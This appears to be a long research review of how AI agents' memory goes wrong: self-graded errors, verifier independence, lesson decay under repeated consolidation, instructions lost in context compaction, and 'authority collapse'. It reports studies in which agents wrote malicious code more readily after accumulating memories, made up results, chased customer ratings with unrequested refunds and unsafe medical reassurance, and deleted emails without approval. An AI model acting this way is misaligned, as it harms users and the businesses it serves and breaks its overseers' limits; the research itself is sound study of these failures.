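| Eventually | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

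The errors grow at first but then level off, because wrong memory makes the agent worse without making it fail every time. A stricter grader admits fewer errors, and the cleaner memory then causes fewer new ones. A stronger dependence on memory increases the wrong share. With L back at 0.76, a k of 0.60 would bring it to about 72%. At k = 0.68, an agent with only wrong memory would fail every task, and the wrong share would reach 100%.

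In the BIRD runs, 42% of trusted entries were wrong, close to the predicted 45%.

### How much the match shows

The model makes simplifying assumptions. It treats each round of new entries as if it replaced the old ones, whereas the BIRD agent never deleted anything. It holds leniency, sensitivity and task difficulty constant. It also assumes that the harness retrieves a typical sample of trusted memory, although similar questions may retrieve entries with the same mistake. The straight line is only approximate, since it predicts a 70% error rate when all the retrieved entries are trusted but wrong, and the agent's actual rate was 61%.

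The close match is weaker evidence of feedback than it appears. Asadolahi and colleagues estimated the model's inputs from the same BIRD data that supplied the observed 42%. The agent's overall error rate was about 46%. Applying Bayes' rule to that rate, L and s gives 42% whatever caused the errors, so the model was unlikely to miss by much.

The 28% figure "without feedback" describes an agent that always retrieves clean memory, not an agent that has no memory. Without memory, the BIRD agent got 47.6% of questions wrong. If it had graded those results with the same leniency and sensitivity, about 43% of the results it approved would have been wrong, almost the same share as with memory. Consulting its flawed memory therefore probably did not make the agent's stored results worse, though a cleaner memory might have made them better.

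There is also some doubt about k, because a confusing database could lead to both wrong stored queries and a wrong new query even if the memory had no influence. The slope stayed between 0.32 and 0.40 within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, so question difficulty alone is unlikely to explain it. But the levels do not separate easy databases from confusing ones. A better test is to change the stored grades and watch what the agent does. The researchers did this too, but first they needed a way to tell which grades were wrong.

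### Why a second opinion may repeat the mistake

A stronger model asked to check the grades may repeat the agent's mistakes. Suppose the support agent misread an ambiguous sentence in the refund handbook. The stronger model may approve the refund too, because it misreads the sentence the same way or finds the agent's explanation plausible. A check against the shop's payment rules would not depend on how anyone reads that sentence.

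Asadolahi and colleagues turn this into a condition that they call the Error-Independence Assumption. A useful verifier must track the truth, and its errors must not follow those of the original grader. Let U be the true value of a result, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The self-grade's error is b = r − U, where r is the self-grade, and the verifier's error is v = V − U, where V is the verifier's score. A system can correct a grade by moving it part of the way, α, towards the verifier's score. The remaining error is then

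b′ = (1 − α)b + αv

The verifier's error can be split into a part that repeats the grader's error and a part that is uncorrelated with it, v = βb + n. Substituting this gives

b′ = [1 − α(1 − β)]·b + αn

If β is 1, the bracket equals 1 for every α, so the correction leaves the old error in place and adds the verifier's noise. If β is 0 and there is no noise, setting α to 1 removes the error completely.

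Asadolahi and colleagues describe error independence as a necessary condition, but their derivation rules out only verifiers that repeat all of the grader's error or more (β ≥ 1). Smaller shared errors reduce a verifier's benefit but don't necessarily eliminate it. For example, a noiseless verifier that repeated half of the grader's error would still remove 75% of the error's variance if the system replaced the grader's scores with the verifier's.

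### Judges, panels and evidence

The researchers tried several verifiers on the 300 graded answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. One had Haiku answer each question repeatedly and used the agreement between its answers as the score. Another had Haiku act as a hostile judge of its own answers. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 also judged the answers, separately and as a panel. Only the remaining verifier had new evidence, which it got by searching for external information about each question.

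The table gives each verifier's correlation with the truth and the correlation between its errors and those of the self-grades. The last column shows how well the stored grades tracked the truth after the system lowered the grades of entries the verifier doubted. That figure was 0.22 before any correction.

| Verifier | Correlation with truth | Correlation with self-grade errors | Grades' correlation with truth after correction |
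|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-based check | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Haiku as hostile judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Haiku, repeated answers | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 sizes | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The errors in repeated answers were almost unrelated to those in the self-grades, but the repeated answers barely tracked the truth. The larger GPT-5.4 models tracked it a little better but shared more of Haiku's errors. Even the best single model judge, GPT-5.4, performed far worse than the retrieval-based check.

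The panel did no better because its members tended to make the same mistakes. The errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69. Averaging the scores of two judges with equally large errors and that correlation leaves about 85% of the error variance, compared with 50% if the errors were unrelated. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even the best combination of the judges' scores, found using the correct answers, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the truth.

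Lowering every grade by the same amount doesn't solve the problem either. If a right entry and a wrong entry both have a grade of 1, a rule that uses only the grade must treat them the same way. A correction has to use other information about each entry.

The results cannot separate the benefit of independent errors from the benefit of better information, because the retrieval-based check had information that the other verifiers lacked. For factual questions, searching for evidence can be close to looking up the answer. A model judge that could search might have done well too, so the experiment does not show that model judges are useless. The sample also contained very few correct entries that Haiku trusted, so the correlations depend heavily on a small number of answers.

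Within those limits, the practical gain was large. With the retrieval-based check, the correction lowered the grades of 123 of the 144 trusted entries, and none of those 123 was right. Of the 21 entries still trusted, 15 were right, so the share of trusted entries that were right rose from 10% to 71%. Lowering 123 grades at random would have removed about 13 of the 15 right entries from the trusted set.

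### LUCID and the database agent

Asadolahi and colleagues call this correction method LUCID. It lowers the grades of suspect entries but does not change their text, solve the task again or consult correct answers. BIRD needed different checks from the factual questions, because the way a query runs can reveal an error. LUCID flagged a stored query in any of these cases:

- The query failed, timed out or gave different results when run twice.
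- It returned nothing although the question called for an answer.
- It filtered on a name or similar text that was absent from the question, a sign that the agent had copied the text from another task.

These checks miss many errors, since a wrong query can run smoothly and return plausible data. That need not matter as long as the flags are usually right. Let ρ be the share of flagged entries that are actually wrong, g the average benefit of lowering a wrong entry's grade, and h the average harm of lowering a right one's. Lowering the flagged grades helps on average if

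ρ·g > (1 − ρ)·h

About 90% of the entries LUCID flagged were wrong, compared with roughly 46% of all entries. At that precision, LUCID is worth using unless a mistaken correction does more than nine times as much harm as a justified one does good.

The researchers compared three versions of the agent. The one without memory answered 52.4% of questions correctly. The one with self-graded memory averaged 54.0% over two runs with different question orders (53.8% and 54.2%). LUCID, the third version, used the same agent and question orders but changed the stored grades, and it averaged 56.9% (55.7% and 58.1%). The confidence interval for its advantage over self-graded memory excluded zero in both runs.

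This is better evidence than the match between the feedback model and the wrong share, because the researchers changed the grades and the agent's performance improved. But there were only two runs, and the gain was twice as large in one as in the other. The BIRD test had no control that lowered the same number of grades at random, so it does not show directly how much the choice of entries mattered. Asadolahi and colleagues also do not name the model behind the agent, so it is hard to tell how far the result applies to other systems.

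Self-graded memory helped even though the grader approved three-quarters of the agent's errors. The fitted line offers a possible explanation, since it predicts an error rate below the no-memory rate of 47.6% as long as fewer than about 41% of the retrieved entries are trusted but wrong. The actual average was about 34%. A correct query for the same database can show the agent which tables to use, and that may outweigh the harm from a wrong query retrieved with it.

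### When self-graded experience is good enough

Ouyang and colleagues found larger gains from self-judged experience. They tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. The agent started with an empty memory, received tasks one at a time, and never saw the correct outcomes. The comparison included Synapse, which stores trajectories, and AWM, which stores reusable workflows. The table shows success rates in per cent.

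| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Synapse | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| AWM | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |
| ReasoningBank with five attempts per task | 51.8 | 56.3 | 48.8 |

ReasoningBank raised success rates by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points compared with having no memory. It also shortened the agents' runs, for example from an average of 8.8 steps to 7.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results differ from those of Wang and colleagues, whose agents did better on average with stored trajectories than with stored lessons. ReasoningBank's lessons describe general strategies and include warnings from failures, so the two studies tested different kinds of lessons.

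Asadolahi and colleagues accept the gains and suggest that self-grading works when results that look right usually are right. This may be true more often on websites, where a failed search or a rejected form can leave visible signs in the trajectory. A wrong database query may return a neat table with no visible sign of the error. A wrong grade may also do less harm when the agent is storing general lessons. Unlike a wrong fact or query, advice to check every page of search results can be sound even if it came from a failed attempt. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

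The last row of the table shows a way to make self-judged experience more useful without correct answers. The agent tries the same task five times, and a model compares the attempts to find reasoning that holds up across them. This can expose a mistake that occurs in only one attempt, but it is less likely to expose a misunderstanding that all five share. That may be why agreement between repeated answers was such a poor sign of correctness in the test with Claude Haiku 4.5.

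We should therefore expect mixed results from self-grading. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the coarse model filter helped one agent and hurt another. Before relying on self-grades, a designer can check a sample of past results by hand to estimate L and s and see whether the grader's approval makes a wrong result less likely.

### When accurate feedback rewards the wrong action

Suppose a customer asks about a shop's exchange policy, and the agent gives her a refund she never requested. She rates the conversation 98 out of 100. The memory entry "refund issued, satisfaction 98" is true, unaltered and correctly labelled, and even a perfectly accurate grader of customer satisfaction would approve it. It is still a bad example for the agent to follow, because the shop wants the agent to explain its policy without giving away money. An independent verifier would help only if it checked the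 action against the shop's policy rather than the customer's rating.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call problems of this kind "misevolution", meaning that an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour. They also studied agents that retrain their models or write their own tools. In the memory experiments, the underlying models did not change.

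### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

One experiment ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past work, with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through 50 real software problems three times, and its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then placed the resulting memories in the prompt and gave it the 160 requests for malicious code in the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

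The refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the model neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack. The memories came from ordinary software repairs, so the agent had not practised writing malicious code. Refusals also fell, from 46.3% to 11.9%, in a test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, and a different memory method.

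The effect is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the content of the memories may not be the only cause. The prompt with memories also included an instruction to learn from successful tasks and use their strategies to complete the current one, while the prompt without memories only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. Shao and colleagues did not test that instruction without the memories, or with unrelated text of the same length, so either the stored strategies or the repeated emphasis on completing tasks could have weakened the refusals.

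The agent regained some of its caution when it was told that memories were only for reference and that it must decide independently. Refusals rose to 66.9%, successful attacks fell to 13.1%, and performance on the software problems stayed at 60%. However, the agent was still far more likely to write malicious code than it had been without memory.

In a smaller test, agents attempted 30 tasks with broken tools, with and without a memory of about 1,300 plans from earlier research tasks. With the memory, the share of tasks in which the agent made up a result rose from 60.0% to 70.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 73.3% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Each increase is only three tasks, so it may be due to chance.

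### Shortcuts that earn high ratings

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases to test whether agents would follow bad examples from customer ratings, with ten each for sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In the customer service cases, the prompt also listed how often each action had succeeded and defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The past experiences favoured an action that pleased users but could harm them or the company.

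In one case, a customer asked only about the exchange policy, but the agent followed its memory and issued a refund. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered a person with a gunshot wound reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told the patient to call emergency services, and explained that a life-threatening injury mattered more than the poor ratings its memory showed for such advice.

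Without memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe response to these requests. With memory, the number of unsafe responses in one run ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the responses, but human judges disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 responses for any model. Eight of GPT-5's unsafe responses were in customer service cases and six were in medical ones, with none in sales or finance.

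These cases show that models often follow a misleading memory. The researchers wrote the experiences themselves and made the harmful shortcut look successful, so the results don't measure how often such a memory would arise on its own. The prompt also stated the satisfaction target, which may have encouraged the agents to pursue it. But a company might well give an agent a similar target, so the design is still relevant to real use.

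Shao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the agent gathered its own experiences. One Qwen2.5-72B model played the customers and another played the support agent, while an evaluator rated each response. The researchers tested the agent on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until the 60th conversation, when unsafe responses rose sharply. The logs showed that the agent had recently given a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a reliable way to get high ratings.

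This test is the closest to the feedback loop in the refund example, but its result is the least certain. The change appeared in a single simulation, measured with ten requests at a time. The evaluator prompt printed in the paper also does not match the refund scenario, because it gives high scores only to a sales representative who lies about a drone's features. It is therefore unclear what the agent's ratings in the simulation were based on.

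### A repeat with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 40-case test with 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Their work shows that the result extends to newer models, but it is not an independent replication because it came from the same laboratory (Shanghai AI Laboratory), involved some of the same researchers, and also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

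The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses without and with memory for six of the models.

| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Qwen3-max | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 |
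| GLM-4.7 | 80 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 |

The effect was clearest in the customer service cases, where unsafe responses were rare or absent in every model without memory but reached 90–100% in ten of the 11 models with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any area, so a misleading memory does not always make a model respond unsafely. The report does not explain why this model was an exception.

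The sales results are harder to interpret. Ten models gave unsafe responses in 40–80% of the sales cases without memory, so memory cannot account for all the unsafe sales responses. Shao and colleagues had found no unsafe responses without memory in the earlier models. The newer models may behave differently, or details of the test or the judging may have changed.

Shao and colleagues had reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4% by telling agents to treat memories as reference material. The effect of prompt warnings varied much more in the newer test. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate fell from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. Gemini 3 Pro improved in all four areas, but 70% of its customer service responses and 80% of its medical responses were still unsafe. The unsafe rates of Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS-36B rose by 20 percentage points in sales, although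 each area had so few cases that this may mean only two more unsafe responses per model.

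## Why does memory get worse when a model rewrites it?

Even if grading is accurate and every stored trajectory is a real success, a model can still draw bad lessons from the trajectories when it consolidates them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave models useful or fully correct experience and had them update their lessons repeatedly. The lessons often helped at first but became less useful with further updates, and in some tests the agents ended up doing worse than with no memory.

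### One pass or a stream of updates

Zhang and colleagues used ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, and also built ARC-AGI Stream, which supplies computer-generated puzzles. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids and writes a program that turns each input grid into its output. Every puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects (such as the largest ones, or those inside a frame) with one of seven changes (such as recolouring or mirroring them). The researchers knew the rule behind each puzzle and had a correct program for it, so they could supply flawless examples and see when a model merged puzzles that had little in common.

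The paper compares two main ways of building a memory from the same trajectories. In one-pass consolidation, a model reads the whole collection and writes its lessons once. In streamed consolidation, the model reads a few trajectories at a time and updates its lessons after each batch, which is closer to how a working agent would learn.

On ALFWorld, streaming lowered success rates by 17 to 38 percentage points compared with a single pass. Both used the same trajectories, so the loss came from how the model processed them. On ScienceWorld, scores under streaming peaked near step 20 and then declined through step 100, sometimes falling below the score without memory. On WebShop, a memory of reusable workflows gave a success rate of 64% after eight examples but only 20% after 128, the same as without memory.

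### Failing on puzzles the model had already solved

In the most striking test, GPT-5.4 worked on 19 puzzles that it had solved without memory. It built its lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles. With a one-pass memory, accuracy stayed at or near 100% even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. With a streamed memory, the model solved only 10 of the 19, or 53%, by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, but the main text and its figure show that this is roughly the share it solved.)

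The starting figure of 100% probably makes the fall look larger than it was. A model that solves each puzzle 60% of the time will score 100% on the puzzles it happened to solve, and will do worse on its next attempt at them even without a faulty memory. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test ten times, the one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and the streamed memory 55.8%. That 14-point difference is a better estimate of the harm from streaming than the fall from 100% to 53%.

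A wider test had a similar result. It covered the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory. The model's average on them fell from 58.5% to 38.5% after ten rounds of consolidation. The starting average would have been at least 79% if the model had reliably solved 19 of the puzzles.

The wider test also gives stronger evidence that consolidated memory hurts performance. Without memory, the model solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten runs. With consolidated memory, ten runs solved only 22 puzzles after the first round and 20 after the tenth. A puzzle with a 50% chance of success per run has about a one in a thousand chance of failing ten times in a row, so bad luck can't explain the 13 puzzles the model no longer solved.

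*Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier described a more abrupt failure called "context collapse", in which a model rewrites its whole accumulated memory and shrinks it to a much shorter, less informative summary. The paper's method, ACE, tries to avoid this by making small, itemised changes. In the later study, ACE's score on AppWorld still fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5.

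### Frontier agents that manage their own memory

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a capable agent does better when it decides for itself what to revise. They used OpenCode, a coding agent, gave each model its maximum reasoning budget, and let it freely inspect, edit and delete its memory. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on 50 ARC-AGI Stream puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step of the peak | Step 400 |
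|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

By step 400, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than without memory, and GLM 5.2 was back at its starting level. Claude Sonnet 5 had also declined from its peak but still scored eight points higher with memory than without it, which contradicts the paper's statement that every model fell to or below its starting level.

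With 50 puzzles, each puzzle is worth two points, so GPT-5.5's peak was one puzzle above its score without memory. Measuring a fall from the highest of several noisy scores also exaggerates it. The final score can never be above the peak, so noise would produce some decline even if memory quality stayed constant. The 22-point falls of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are too large for this alone to explain, but the two smaller falls are less certain. The same problem affects a test of seven published memory systems, each of which declined from its peak in at least one setting.

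The researchers also tested whether long prompts were the cause. They lengthened the prompt from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) by adding unsolved puzzles. GPT-5.5 lost 2.2 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.6. Extreme length therefore does little harm by itself, but the test didn't measure the effect of growth below 99,000 tokens.

### Raw trajectories as a baseline

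If consolidation adds value, an agent should succeed more often with lessons than with the trajectories they came from. Zhang and colleagues compared putting the trajectories themselves into the prompt with using three methods that write lessons (ACE, AWM and Dynamic Cheatsheet). These are the average success rates on ALFWorld over four repetitions, in per cent.

| Model | No memory | All trajectories | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
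|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.6 | 91.1 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.5 | 81.9 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 48.2 |

Trajectories won easily here, but results on other benchmarks were mixed. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 68% of tasks without memory, 66% with all the trajectories and 74% with ACE. On WebShop, GPT-5-mini scored 59 with AWM's workflows and 53 with all the trajectories. Trajectories are still a strong baseline that any new memory method should have to beat.

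On these benchmarks, the "raw" trajectories were short summaries of individual attempts. The lessons differed in that a model had merged several attempts into one rule. The comparison is therefore evidence against merging attempts, but weaker evidence about the effect of condensing a single attempt.

In ARC-AGI Stream, the agent could keep an example, delete it or turn several into a lesson. GPT-5.4 quickly filled its store of examples and wrote few lessons. The examples alone gave nearly all the benefit, while the lessons alone never did better than no memory.

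Letting an agent decide when to consolidate its memory did not consistently help. In ten repeated runs with one new example per update, such an agent scored 49.0% after 400 examples, compared with 43.2% for an agent that had to consolidate every time. The agent that had to consolidate scored higher with eight examples per update (47.8% to 39.8%) and with 32 (59.0% to 55.4%). Including the original examples in the prompt and consolidating many examples at once improved results more reliably.

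### Which part of an update does the damage?

A streamed update can lose information in three ways. The model may leave out something important when it turns an example into a lesson. Its existing lessons may bias how it reads the new example. The model may also damage an old lesson when it rewords it. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see and do during each update. Without memory, the model solved 38.6% of the test puzzles.

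| Method | Sees old lessons | Can delete | Can edit | Accuracy after 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary streamed consolidation | Yes | Yes | Yes | 43.2% |
| Add only | Yes | No | No | 50.0% |
| Add and delete | Yes | Yes | No | 64.0% |
| Add only, old lessons hidden | No | No | No | 70.0% |
| Original examples, no lessons | – | – | – | 76.6% |

The clearest evidence against editing is that accuracy was about 21 points higher when the model could add and delete lessons but not edit them than under ordinary consolidation. Hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add new ones raised accuracy by almost as much, 20 points. Zhang and colleagues call editing the most damaging step, but the influence of old lessons on new ones seems about as harmful. The table gives no error ranges for the three restricted versions, and accuracy under ordinary consolidation varied by almost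 seven points from run to run, so small differences in the table may not be real.

The best version with lessons still scored lower than the original examples, which included working program code. Examples in plain language scored 70.4%, about the same as the best lessons. Part of the remaining gap may therefore exist because the model can easily reuse code on a similar puzzle but has to write it again when given only a description.

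Hiding old lessons from the model is impractical because it cannot see what it has already written and keeps adding duplicates. With eight examples per update, the memory grew to almost five times as many entries as when the model could see the old ones, and eventually it no longer fit in the prompt. Hiding the lessons also did not help at that batch size, probably because 50 updates give old errors fewer chances to spread than 400 updates do.

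Another repair left the damaged memory unchanged and used an automatic search to find a better prompt, which raised accuracy with a streamed memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The new prompt told the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and to work from the puzzle's own examples first. Some of the harm therefore came from how much the model relied on the lessons. Similarly, the coding agent in Shao and colleagues' tests regained some caution when told that its memories were only for reference.

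### Wrong grouping, lost conditions and narrow experience

In ARC-AGI Stream, models often produced faulty lessons by merging examples from different puzzle types, especially when they had to consolidate eight new examples at every step. With more time, they could tell the types apart. An agent free to keep examples eventually had all six types in memory, but only after 71 steps and 568 examples. Batches that mixed task types also damaged ALFWorld memories faster than batches with a single type.

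Merging can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. For the support agent, "refund machines that arrive cracked" and "inspect machines that the customer dropped" might become "refund cracked machines", which is the wrong rule for machines that the customer dropped. Zhang and colleagues saw this in ALFWorld, where lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent on tasks that also required cleaning the object.

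They measured the same effect in ScienceWorld over a sequence of 15 tasks. One version of the agent wrote a new memory for each task, while the other kept consolidating everything it had learned so far. The second agent's total score was 203 points lower. A model judging the entries flagged about five times as many overgeneralised lessons and about 20 times as many useless ones in the second agent's memory as in the first's. In WebShop, the success rate rose after the researchers removed a single workflow that kept sending the agent to the next page of results when it should have bought the product.

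Lessons can also become too narrow. When GPT-5.4 repeatedly consolidated puzzles of one type, it still solved those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. A model that sees only a few similar cases may describe their shared details instead of the method that solved them. If every refund in the support agent's memory involved an espresso machine, the agent might learn a rule about espresso machines even though the shop's policy covers all damaged goods.

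The damaged memories contained confidently worded instructions that had never been true, whereas in ordinary forgetting, old knowledge fades as new knowledge arrives. Deleting the original trajectories would leave the agent unable to discover that the instructions were false.

### Instructions lost in compaction

A model also decides what to keep during compaction, when the harness shortens the context of a running task. The model's summary usually covers the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. It can look complete even if it omits a restriction on how the agent may do the work.

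Wang, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) with an email agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. A user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the user then sent a neutral message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

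The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary lost the instruction, but in only two of the 25 in which the summary kept it. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The summary sometimes described the task as deleting spam when the user had asked only for suggestions, so the repeated instruction conflicted with a false account of what the user wanted.

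The same researchers built ConPACT, a set of tests with 15 instructions and 50 long histories for each of three settings: chat, tool use and online research. Compaction kept only 17% of the instructions on average. That average includes two simple methods that don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual words. Both lost practically every instruction placed at the start. GPT-5.4-mini did much better in some settings, keeping as many as 98% of instructions, but it kept only 6.7% in the worst one.

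The chat histories were also artificial. Each one joined about 128 separate conversations, so a model might reasonably have treated an early instruction as part of a finished conversation. A further test avoided this problem by pairing each of 126 requirements from real software issues with a single coding run. No method kept more than 28.6% of the requirements.

Users can make an instruction slightly more likely to survive compaction. Calling it important raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% in one tool-use test. Shorter histories helped more, with retention reaching about 90% in the best case at 10,000 tokens. But compacting earlier also means compacting more often, and each round can lose more information.

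A more dependable approach is to store instructions separately from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness added after the summary. The list preserved 90–95% of the instructions. When another model had to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it, it was correct 93–96% of the time, compared with about 54%, close to chance, after ordinary compaction.

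Shah and Kathrotia suggest that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss of instructions. They cite tests on coding tasks in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising. But those tests measured whether agents solved the tasks, not whether they followed instructions. The method that keeps only the last five turns rewrites nothing and still loses early instructions, so the loss depends on whether the user's own messages stay in the prompt.

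### Facts and decisions after repeated summaries

A single summary can also lose most of the facts in a long record. In *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), Claude summarised 2,000 facts about drugs in about 3,000 characters. It could then answer 40% of questions about the facts, and for the other 60% it said it did not have the information rather than making up an answer. The summary had only 1.5 characters per fact, so heavy losses were unavoidable, and the result reflects the extreme compression more than any weakness in the model.

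A second test is more informative because the summary had room for everything that mattered. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project decisions in an 88-turn conversation, choosing ones that a model would be unlikely to guess, such as a limit of seven retries where the usual default is three. On average, 91% of the decisions survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The model kept working confidently and went against the decisions it had lost.

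The two tests differ in whether anything alerts the model to the missing fact. A question about the fact gives the model a chance to notice that it doesn't know the answer. When the model writes code, nobody asks about the retry limit, so it uses the usual value without noticing a problem. Zahn and Chana measured the losses partly to argue for their proposed solution, a database of separate facts, but the fall from 91% to 46% agrees with the results from ConPACT.

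### Authority collapse

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the source of Shah and Kathrotia's "authority collapse", in which a stored claim loses the limits on its use. In the paper's example, the memory "The user lives in Seattle" may come from the user herself or from a third party. Only the user's own statement permits the agent to change her address, but the stored sentence no longer shows who provided the information. The problem remains even if she does live in Seattle.

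To measure this, the researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other a tool or the assistant stated it and the user never endorsed it. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems, with seven models.

Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, meaning that each of the 48 produced at least one such memory out of 350. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one version of the instructions, stored none of the unendorsed claims. On average, the models gave too much authority to 17.8% of the unendorsed claims, stored 8.2% with suitable limits and left out the remaining 74%. When they did store such a claim, they gave it too much authority about two times in three.

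Telling the models to keep track of who made a claim and any uncertainty about it helped considerably. In a version that required them to store the claim, the instruction cut the share stored with too much authority from 55.8% to 9.9%. It did not lower the number of claims they kept.

In a later test, agents received each claim without its source, along with a task that required the claim. They acted on it in 50.3% of the cases where they lacked permission and 49.4% of the cases where they had it, so they could not tell the two kinds of case apart. Stating the source in the memory's text lowered unauthorised actions only to 40.5%.

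Authority labels worked much better. These are separate fields that state what an entry may be used for, for example by marking it as authorised by the user or as coming from an unendorsed source. With correct labels, unauthorised actions fell to 5.8% on average, while authorised ones rose slightly to 53.9%. But GPT-5.4 mini still acted without permission in 33.1% of cases.

In practice, a system has to assign the labels itself. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message that supported each memory, and a fixed rule then chose the label from the sender's role. In a test that ran from conversation to action, this reduced unauthorised actions from 59 out of 350 to none, while successful authorised actions stayed at about 40%. They had chosen the best labelling model and one of the best acting models beforehand, so the result shows what a good combination can achieve. Even with none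 in 350 attempts, the true rate of unauthorised actions could still be almost 1%.

The rule was also simpler than a company would want, because it treated everything from a tool as unendorsed. The shop's support agent should presumably trust its own payment system more than a web page, so someone would have to decide which tools have authority over which actions. A label also cannot restore a claim that consolidation left out. The memory-writing model dropped 94 of the 350 authorised claims, which accounts for fewer than half of the 210 authorised actions that failed. In the other failures, the claim was in memory, but the agent still did not carry out the right action.

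### When a wrong memory is worse than an empty one

A model that finds a wrong answer in its memory can repeat it, while a model that finds nothing has a reason to look the answer up or admit that it doesn't know. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested this difference with simple problems. For example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2. The model wrongly accepts that the pens cost $27 and calculates a total of $55. In a later session, the user says that the cost of the pens was wrong but doesn't give the right figure.

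If the memory contains the list of items, the model can calculate 7 × 4 + 9 × 2 and get $46. If it contains only "the total was $55", the model cannot work out the right answer, because the prices are gone. Better models can do more with a partly preserved list, but they did not solve the problem of a missing one.

Four of the eight models Kwon tested repeated the wrong total in this situation. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, usually declined to answer. But when they had to fill in a field that didn't allow "unknown", as many software tools require, they entered the old wrong value 72–100% of the time. They never entered it in the same field when their memory was empty.

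Kwon found a similar pattern in τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which agents use tools. Given a way to pass the case to a person, the strongest models took the wrong action at most 7% of the time. Without that option, three of four took the wrong action, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused. A support agent with a doubtful refund rule in memory therefore needs a way to ask a supervisor, because it is more likely to apply the rule if it can only enter a refund amount.

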